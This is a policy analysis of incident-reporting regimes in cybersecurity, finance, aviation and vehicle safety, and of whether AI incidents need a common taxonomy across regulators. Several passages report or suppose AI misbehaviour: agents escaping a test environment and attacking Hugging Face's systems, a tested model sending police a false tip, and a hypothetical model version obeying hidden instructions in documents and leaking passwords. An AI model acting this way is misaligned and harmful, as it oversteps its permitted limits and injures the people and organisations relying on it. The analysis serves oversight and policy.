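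Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), a consultant's account of a GAO panel held in July, describes the reporting deadlines a financial firm could face. One incident could require a report within 72 hours to the credit union regulator, within 24 to 72 hours under the proposed CIRCIA rule, and within four business days to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If all three periods began at 9 a.m. on a Friday and the firm paid no ransom, the first two reports would be due on Monday morning and the last on Thursday. The periods seldom begin together, though, because the SEC's begins when the company decides that the incident matters to investors.

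Electricity companies can use one form for two regimes. The Department of Energy collects reports of grid emergencies on a form called OE-417, and companies may submit the same form under the cybersecurity standard of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability rules. The shared form saves work, but the two regimes still have different reporting thresholds. In the standard's first four years, companies filed 16 reports under it, and none described an event that met its definition of a "Reportable Cyber Security Incident". The standard grew partly out of an earlier mismatch between what utilities reported to the department and what reached NERC, which was among the evidence when federal energy regulators ordered broader reporting in 2018.

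CISA has not yet finished the CIRCIA rule. It missed an October 2025 deadline, then cancelled public meetings in the spring of 2026 when its funding lapsed. It sent a final version to the White House on 1 October, and the review was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026), more than four and a half years after Congress passed the act. *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (Federal News Network, 2026) quotes the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, but the text is not yet public, so nobody outside government can check this.

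The most useful part of the rule may be its exception for companies that already send another agency a substantially similar report. Such a company could satisfy both agencies with a single filing, and CISA has said it wants to explore this with the financial sector. The two agencies would need to agree that their forms match closely enough, and they would need to share reports quickly. They could keep different definitions, since a bank could file its existing report whenever either rule applied.

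CISA has improved its form without waiting for the rule. The version it released on 9 November includes questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider. It uses terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques that security staff already use, to describe what the attackers did. CISA hopes the detail will help it connect attacks that would otherwise look unrelated. This is the closest of these federal efforts to a shared taxonomy, and CISA could adopt it by editing a web page because no legal duty depends on which technique a company selects. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

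### One portal for six European laws

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a different approach in its Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI that postponed parts of the AI Act. Companies would report cyber and data incidents through a "single-entry point", a portal run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists six laws the proposal would affect: NIS2, the GDPR, and laws on banks' computer systems, critical services, electronic identity and connected products.

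Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the portal would not change what triggers a NIS2 report, what it must contain or when it is due. ENISA would check each report's format and forward it to the right national authority. A company would spend less time finding out where to send a report, but it would still have to work out which laws applied and provide the information each one required. *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), by the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, therefore called for one template and better aligned deadlines. It also asked for the portal to accept reports under the AI Act, which the proposal left out.

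France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden opposed the portal in March 2026. Their paper, the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026), makes three main objections. A central portal would come between victims and the national response teams, which help them as well as collecting reports. Most organisations would gain little because they operate in only one or a few countries. A single store of every country's weaknesses would also attract attackers.

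The six governments instead proposed a website that would tell companies where to report but would not collect reports itself. They also wanted governments to align deadlines and templates, harmonise definitions and agree on a common set of data. They objected that a portal without these changes would add a layer to the system without simplifying it. That criticism is fair, but their own plan also put off the hard part. The website could open without any agreement on definitions, and each country would keep control of its reports.

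By June the governments were discussing a draft article on a "national entry point". The Council, which represents them, agreed on its negotiating position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that talks with the Parliament would follow. After a year there is no portal, and no evidence yet of how much one would help.

### Common fields and grouped incidents in finance

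Financial regulators began by defining shared terms. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from the world's largest economies, published a Cyber Lexicon of about 50 terms in November 2018. Authorities could choose whether to use the definitions in their own rules. In 2023 the FSB revised its definition of a "cyber incident". The original included events that only put a system at risk or broke a security policy, but the new one required an adverse effect on security. An authority that had copied the 2018 definition into its rules would therefore count some events as incidents that an authority using the 2023 definition would not, although both could say they followed the lexicon.

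In April 2025 the FSB published FIRE, the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange. FIRE is a set of defined fields, many of them optional, with a version that software can read. It covers operational failures as well as cyberattacks. Each national authority decides whether to use it, which fields to require, who must report, by when and above what threshold.

Common fields could save considerable work for a bank that operates in many countries. Suppose ten authorities each ask 50 questions about an incident, and 40 of these have the same meaning everywhere. If the authorities word them differently, the bank prepares 500 answers. With common fields, it prepares the 40 shared answers once and ten more for each authority, or 140 in all. The FSB took more than six years to get from its lexicon to FIRE, which is too new for there to be much evidence of how much work it has saved in practice.

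The EU has gone further, because it can make binding law. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, more than four years after the Commission proposed it. Firms in every member state use the same thresholds, deadlines and template. Each reports to one national authority, which passes the report to the European supervisors. If an incident affects critical services, a firm must report it when it crosses at least two thresholds, or when an attacker has gained access that could lead to a loss of data. The main numerical thresholds are these:

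| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients affected | More than 10% of those who use the service, or more than 100,000 |
| Transactions affected | More than 10% of the daily average |
| Time | More than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime for critical functions |
| Geography | Effects in at least two member states |
| Cost | More than €100,000 |

DORA also has the rule on repeated incidents that Gomez and colleagues took as a model. If minor incidents occur at least twice in six months and appear to have the same root cause, the firm assesses them together. Suppose a faulty AI model takes down a bank's payment service for three hours. The outage affects 40,000 of the bank's million customers and costs €60,000, so it crosses only the downtime threshold. Two months later the same fault causes an identical outage. The combined cost is now €120,000, which also crosses the cost threshold,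 so the bank must report.

The rule applies only within one firm. If the same fault hit 30 such banks once each, it would affect 1.2 million customers and cost €1.8 million, and none of the banks would have to report it. European supervisors can also look for shared weaknesses by directly overseeing technology companies that many financial firms depend on. Their first list of these companies, from November 2025, had 19 entries, including the cloud businesses of Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

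### Aviation's occurrence categories

Aviation has had a common system for much longer. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, countries share one definition of an accident and send ICAO reports in a common format called ADREP (Accident/Incident Data Reporting), which dates from the 1970s. In 1999 ICAO and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a US partnership of government and industry, formed a group to write a common list of categories for what can happen to an aircraft, such as "runway excursion" or "loss of control in flight".

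Coders assign every category that applies. If an engine fails and the pilots then lose control, the accident goes in both categories, so nobody has to decide which matters more. The category totals therefore add up to more than the number of accidents.

The list let safety officials compare accidents across countries and choose which kinds to tackle first. The US partnership did this, and the Federal Aviation Administration reports that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. New equipment and training achieved much of that, and other things were improving too, so the figure does not show how much the categories contributed.

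Agreeing on how to rate risk took longer. A 2014 EU law called for a common European method of rating the risk in each reported event, because countries were using different methods, but national authorities did not have to start using it until 2023. MIT's reviewers had the same difficulty with AI incidents and agreed poorly on their severity.

### NHTSA's order on automated vehicles

NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, got usable data within a year by defining narrowly which crashes to report. In June 2021 it ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes that involved automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance. A crash counts if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. For cars with driver assistance, the crash must also have had a listed outcome, such as a death, a trip to hospital or an inflated airbag. A company can check these criteria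 without deciding whether the software caused the crash.

NHTSA published the first results in June 2022. Over about ten months, companies had reported 392 crashes of cars with driver assistance, 273 (70%) of which involved Teslas. Honda came next with 90. NHTSA warned readers not to rank the companies by these numbers, because the reports did not include how far each company's cars had driven with the system on, and because companies learned of crashes in different ways. Teslas send data to the manufacturer automatically, whereas some other companies relied on customer complaints.

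Two manufacturers can apply the same definition correctly and still report very different numbers of crashes, because they learn of crashes in different ways. If each manufacturer's cars have 100 reportable crashes, and the first learns of 90 from its cars' data while the second learns of 20 from complaints, the first will appear four and a half times as dangerous. A regulator that collected reports of AI failures would face the same problem, since a developer that monitors its agents closely will find more to report than one that does not.

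The reports have been more useful for finding individual faults. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, covering about 2.4 million cars, after identifying four reports of crashes in poor visibility. The month before, the robotaxi company Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million because its reports on one crash left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian, an omission that the fixed reporting form made easy to prove.

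NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting order in June 2025. It gave companies five days instead of one to report serious crashes, and stopped requiring reports of minor self-driving car crashes that caused less than $1,000 of damage. An analyst who compared totals from before and after the change could wrongly conclude that driving had become safer.

### Do these forms name the AI model?

If a frontier model caused an incident in one of these sectors, the regulator would probably not learn which model it was from the standard fields:

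| Form | Closest field | What it would identify |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's form of November 2026 | Type of incident and attack technique | How an attacker got in |
| DORA template | Whether the incident came from an outside supplier | The bank's supplier, which may have bought the model from someone else |
| FIRE | Details of outside suppliers | The same |
| ADREP | Make, model and series of the aircraft | The aircraft, not the software inside it |
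| NHTSA's crash report | Version of the driving system | The driving system, not any general-purpose model inside it |

CISA's options also fit poorly when an AI agent exceeds its instructions, because the agent is not an outside hacker and "insider threat" normally refers to a person. MITRE ATT&CK describes adversaries' behaviour, so it could record what OpenAI's agents did inside Hugging Face's systems but not that they had escaped from a test. Mascellino's account of the new form mentions no question about AI.

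Even if incident reports had a field for the AI model involved, victims would often be unable to fill it in. CISA's proposed rule requires the organisation that suffers an incident to report it, and Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it when it disclosed its breach. A bank can get this information more easily when its own supplier's software fails, because their contract can require the supplier to name the model.

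NHTSA comes closest because its form has a field for the software version. Manufacturers can ask NHTSA to keep the entry confidential, and many have. The agency's staff can still group those crashes by version, but outside researchers cannot tell whether a fault disappeared after an update.

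## Does coordination require a common taxonomy?

Many people who study AI incidents want regulators to sort them into the same categories. Abraham and colleagues would extend the EU's reporting duty to all types of AI incident, ideally classified under one taxonomy, such as a combination of MIT's categories of risk and CSET's categories of harm. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, propose a single set of fields for every sector and region. The case for common categories rests on five premises:

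1. Many sectors use the same model, so one fault in it appears in several regulators' files.
2. No single regulator sees enough cases to recognise the fault.
3. Regulators must therefore pool their reports to find it.
4. They can pool reports only if they sort them into common categories.
5. They can agree on those categories, and keep them current, soon enough to be useful.

The argument for a common taxonomy is about finding a fault that several sectors share. Regulators need much less shared vocabulary for simpler tasks, such as forwarding a report.

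### One fault in several files

Companies in many sectors build on the same few models, but a fault in one of those models may not appear in anyone's records. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) covers the rules of 20 jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China. Ten had no requirement of their own to report serious AI incidents, although EU law applies directly in two of them, France and Germany. India, Israel and South Korea mostly use reporting channels built for other problems, such as cyberattacks or money laundering. An AI failure that exposes no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment may therefore go unreported, even if its consequences are serious.

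A regulator can make AI-related reports easy to identify without agreeing on terms with anyone else. Israel's money-laundering authority told firms to report suspicions that arise through the use of generative AI or deepfakes, and those reports remain easy to tell apart from the rest.

The fault may also lie outside the model, in the instructions, data or filters that a tool's maker added. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, suggests that more service providers may use several models from different developers, which would make it harder to tell which one failed. Some faults will still reach several regulators, and the premise is true of those.

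### Pooling and its alternatives

A developer is better placed than any regulator to notice a fault across sectors, because requests from hospitals, banks and software firms may all pass through its computers. But the developer can't see what happened to a patient after the model gave its answer. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which 38.3% of incidents were reported by people rather than automated monitors.

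Pooling incident reports matters for faults that are rare or resemble ordinary errors, because five cases in one regulator's files and three in another's would not stand out. It isn't needed for events like the break-in at Hugging Face, which was enough by itself to alarm several governments.

Even then, a regulator could investigate one case thoroughly and warn the others. An investigator who traced the hospital's missing allergy to hidden instructions in a document could alert the banking supervisor without reading any bank reports. GovAI's proposal for independent investigations would help, since it also includes sharing the lessons with the whole industry. But it is hard to choose which case to investigate, because a missing allergy looks like an ordinary mistake until somebody sees others like it, and few regulators could investigate every mistake.

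There is some evidence that pooling reports adds information. In US aviation, one central system receives most reports of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, but Wei and Heim note that at least ten other systems also contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of reports and added details to another 7% that also came from other sources. Officials can recognise two reports of the same collision by its aircraft, place and time, but AI incidents often lack such clear markers.

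Pooling incident reports also requires a body responsible for it. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, reports under the EU's AI Act go to different bodies, and none has a mandate to consolidate them. Even if every report used the same categories, the reports would remain divided among those bodies.

### Common categories or searchable text

The fourth premise, that pooling requires common categories, is the most doubtful. The evidence for it comes mainly from attempts to compare numbers. Gomez and colleagues point out that banks could monitor their losses against a set tolerance only after the Basel II accord on bank capital gave them common categories of loss. OpenAI and Anthropic measure harm to users differently, so nobody can add or compare their figures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes both companies, warns in *Information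 Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that vague definitions lead companies to report differently, which makes the data hard to compare.

Linking two reports of the same incident is easier than comparing two totals. When Kumar and colleagues merged duplicates in their registry of agent incidents, they matched records by exact identifiers, shared sources or quotations, the vendor and date, and similar titles, and a person then checked every proposed match. They did not need to agree on what kind of failure each incident was before matching the records. They also gave each record a permanent number that does not depend on its classification, following the practice in software security, where a CVE number identifies one vulnerability and a separate list called CWE names types of weakness. Two agencies can therefore warn each other about the same CVE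 number while disagreeing about the type of weakness.

*A pragmatic classification framework* goes further by using a language model to read free text. An analyst writes a precise question, and the model checks every record in a database against it. One question was in how many conversations a chatbot had encouraged or failed to discourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm when US users sought support. The model found two matching records in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025.

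The model could find relevant records, but counting was much harder because the total depended on what each record represented and whether a safety test should count. The two records for 2024 each concerned one person. For 2025, the estimate was between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations, because three of the 12 records described large numbers of users and three others were safety tests.

Such a question is a category, but the analyst defines it when needed instead of years in advance. Regulators that are not allowed to exchange confidential files could each apply the same question to their own reports and share only the answers. They would need the original descriptions, and probably some human checking. Popchanovska and colleagues' language model agreed with each annotator more than the annotators agreed with each other, which is encouraging, but a model that agrees with people can also make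 the same mistakes.

Standing categories also help only if people fill them in, and *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes the AI Incident Database's taxonomies as underused. A regulator could make the fields compulsory, but people could still fill them in carelessly.

### Agreeing on categories in time

Sidhu and colleagues argue that governments "must ultimately" reconcile their definitions, but that several taxonomies can coexist. They also write that analysing incidents across a whole population requires a common taxonomy. Coexisting taxonomies are compatible with this requirement if analysts apply one taxonomy to every case and use others where they are helpful.

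The distinction between definitions and taxonomies is sound, but "must" is too strong for sectoral regulators, whose powers depend on their own terms. They could often keep those terms and accept a report written under another regulator's definition, as California's law allows for suitable federal rules. Identical definitions can still leave gaps. The one that California, New York and Illinois share did not clearly cover the Hugging Face breach.

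Agarwal and Nene show how much could improve without changing legal definitions. Their schema has 30 fields, four of which hold confidential details about the submission. They checked the other 26 against the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC as of September 2024. Only five fields were in both databases, and six were in neither, including the application's version and the incident's severity and cause.

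However, Agarwal and Nene argue that a general taxonomy may miss details that matter in essential sectors, so they wrote a separate one for critical digital infrastructure such as telecoms and energy networks. It has four causes of failure: AI misconfiguration, errors in predictive maintenance, security vulnerabilities and human-related errors. An AI agent that leaves its test environment without being told to fits none of these well. An official could choose "misconfiguration" and blame the test environment, or "human-related" and blame the staff, but either way the statistics would not record the agent's own behaviour.

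Sidhu and colleagues describe the same problem over a longer period. A taxonomy based on the technologies in use before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Revising the categories solves that, but the new data cannot then be compared with earlier years. Regulators could reclassify old cases, as medicine does, if they kept the reporter's own words from the start.

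A common list can also make one party's view of harm the standard. Agarwal and Nene object that AIAAIC should not have listed smog from gas turbines at a data centre belonging to the AI company xAI, because no AI application caused it. An engineer looking for software faults would agree, but someone living beside the turbines might not. Separate databases can keep both views, while a single official taxonomy would impose one on everybody who used it, including people who had no part in writing it.

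### A hospital, a bank and a software firm

Suppose a developer releases version 7.2 of a model on 1 June, and the new version sometimes obeys instructions hidden in documents. Three organisations run into the fault:

| | Hospital | Bank | Software firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Medical device regulator | Banking supervisor | Cybersecurity agency |
| Category | Device malfunction | Operational failure | Data breach |
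| Harm | Patient in intensive care | Bad loan | Stolen passwords |
| Date | 4 June | 9 June | 11 June |
| Model version | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| What the system did | Left out an allergy when summarising a referral letter | Approved a loan after reading a payslip | Sent passwords to a stranger after reading a web page |
| Saved evidence | The letter and the tool's log | The payslip and the program's log | The page and the agent's log |

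The last three rows and the date suggest a connection, and together they are probably the minimum needed to spot one, since the categories and harms don't suggest it. A reference number or contact person would also let officials ask for the saved evidence.

The three authorities might receive 1,800 AI reports in June, of which 600 involve version 7.2 and 12 result from the fault: five in hospitals, three in banks and four in software firms. A shared version number narrows the search to 600 reports, which is still too many to investigate. A language model then reads the descriptions and selects cases where a system read an outside document and then did something its user had not asked for. If it finds 90% of the cases caused by the fault and wrongly selects 2% of the rest, it will return about 23 reports, about 11 of them caused by the fault. Officials can then obtain the 23 documents and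 check them for hidden text.

Without the version field, the model would have to search all 1,800 reports and would return about 47. Officials could still check those, but they would struggle to show that the fault began with the June release or to know which developer to call. The hospital may not know the version, in which case its toolmaker would have to supply it.

The lack of common categories becomes a problem when the regulators want to know whether a correction has worked. Suppose the developer issues a correction on 1 July, and each sector has just one case that month. The medical regulator's count falls from five to one. The banking supervisor publishes only a total for operational failures, which goes from 60 to 58. The cybersecurity agency has started to include blocked attempts, so its count rises from four to nine. The three sets of statistics would show a fall, almost no change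 and a rise.

The regulators could resolve this by asking one common question, whether the system carried out an instruction in material it was reading. The answer is yes in 12 cases in June and three in July. If people used the model equally in both months, a fall this large would happen by chance less than one time in 50. The regulators need to share only this category, and they can define it after they have found the fault.

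A fault that nobody suspects is harder to find. The search in June worked because officials already knew roughly what to look for. A standing category for hidden instructions would let them notice an unusual rise in such cases without suspecting one, but only if someone had thought to create the category. Software could instead group similar descriptions without a fixed list, although the OECD's automated monitor split the Hugging Face breach across at least eleven entries. Regulators' files would contain fewer duplicates than the news does, so they might be easier to group.

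Joint action raises a different difficulty, because the regulators may disagree about whether to keep version 7.2 in service when the hospital's case is plainly serious and the bank's is not. Agreeing on severity grades would help them explain the disagreement, but it would not give any of the three authority over the model.

### Scope, staff and powers

Much of what could go wrong in June is unrelated to categories. The bank might have no duty to report one bad loan. Confidentiality rules might stop the medical regulator from showing the letter to the other two, and there might be nobody with time to read 23 reports. If these are the main problems, a better vocabulary would improve the system but not fix it.

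Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and identified seven dimensions on which such systems differ. The last column is a judgement they do not make themselves:

| Dimension | Main options | Would common words settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning, or accountability for harm | No |
| Who submits and receives reports | Companies, employees, users or others; regulators or other bodies | No |
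| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Largely |
| Level of risk | Hazard, exposure to a hazard, near miss or harm | Largely |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | No |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | No |
| Action afterwards | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Partly, since common formats make sharing easier |

Wei and Heim found that few systems serve both goals, because people are unlikely to volunteer information to an agency that may fine them. NASA's aviation programme avoids this problem and has received over two million reports. Yet when US railways copied it, with NASA again in charge, only 23 of 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Fear of lawsuits also discourages reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law kept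 reports out of court proceedings. The lack of a better taxonomy was not the obstacle in any of these cases.

Poorly worded rules can still do harm. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers exploited unclear rules about which documents they had to give NHTSA. They also cite research on state laws that exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification. Some companies used the exemption to stay silent even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed the loophole then received 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. In both cases the regulator needed a more precise rule, and matching another regulator's rule would have helped only if that rule was better.

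Arnold and Llerena make a similar argument about the Hugging Face breach. They list what officials would need to know: how hard it was to escape from the test environment, what pressure the task put on the models, how long OpenAI took to detect and stop the attack, and whether earlier incidents should have warned it. State laws require little more than a date and a short summary. To get the rest, agencies would need the power to write detailed rules and to investigate.

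Information also has to reach people who can use it. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict what officials may share from companies' assessments of their internal AI use, since the federal government may be the only body able to act on a threat to national security. Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act allows European authorities to exchange confidential information with governments that have signed a confidentiality agreement. Such an agreement between the EU and the US would help them share reports more than a common taxonomy would, because without the agreement European authorities may be unable to send the confidential parts.

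Late detection can undermine any reporting form. Hoefer describes a case in which a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. Reporting duties can also be weak. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting, and 19 of them state no consequence for failing to report. Agarwal and Nene (2025) want a standard taxonomy, but *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* also lists missing legal mandates and systematic procedures as gaps.

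Supporters of common categories can reply that a shortage of staff is a reason to have them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that growing volumes of reports may overload regulators, and categories let a small office send each report to the right person. But a few broad categories may be enough for this. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea through one contact point and passes them to the agencies concerned.

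Developers have started with coarse categories. Under a March 2025 agreement, six companies share information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum credits the agreement with concrete safety improvements, though its brief does not specify them. It also warns that companies will share less if taking part can trigger a legal duty to report.

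Gomez and colleagues offer a way to relate the two diagnoses. They describe three layers, each dependent on the one before: data that somebody can collect, definitions of what counts, and triggers for action. Powers and staff mostly affect the data, so they come first. But regulators also need an agreed definition of a harm to tell whether its rate has become abnormal.

### Where the two sides still part

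The main factual disagreement is whether regulators can find unsuspected faults without standing categories. Studies have mostly tested whether language models recognise topics or apply labels that people had already chosen. A harder test would be to give a model a year of unlabelled reports from regulators and check whether it grouped together the cases of a fault that investigators had since confirmed. If it did, the argument for a detailed common taxonomy would be much weaker.

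There is also disagreement about timing. *A pragmatic classification framework* describes a chance to establish common methods before national systems diverge and become hard to change. But categories written now would reflect the failures of 2026, and the agents' escapes that summer did not fit several lists already in use.

Some disputes would remain even if everyone used the same terms. GovAI and the Frontier Model Forum could agree on what a near miss is and still disagree about whether companies should have to report one to the government. GovAI wants the law to require it, while the Forum thinks voluntary channels are generally better for near misses.
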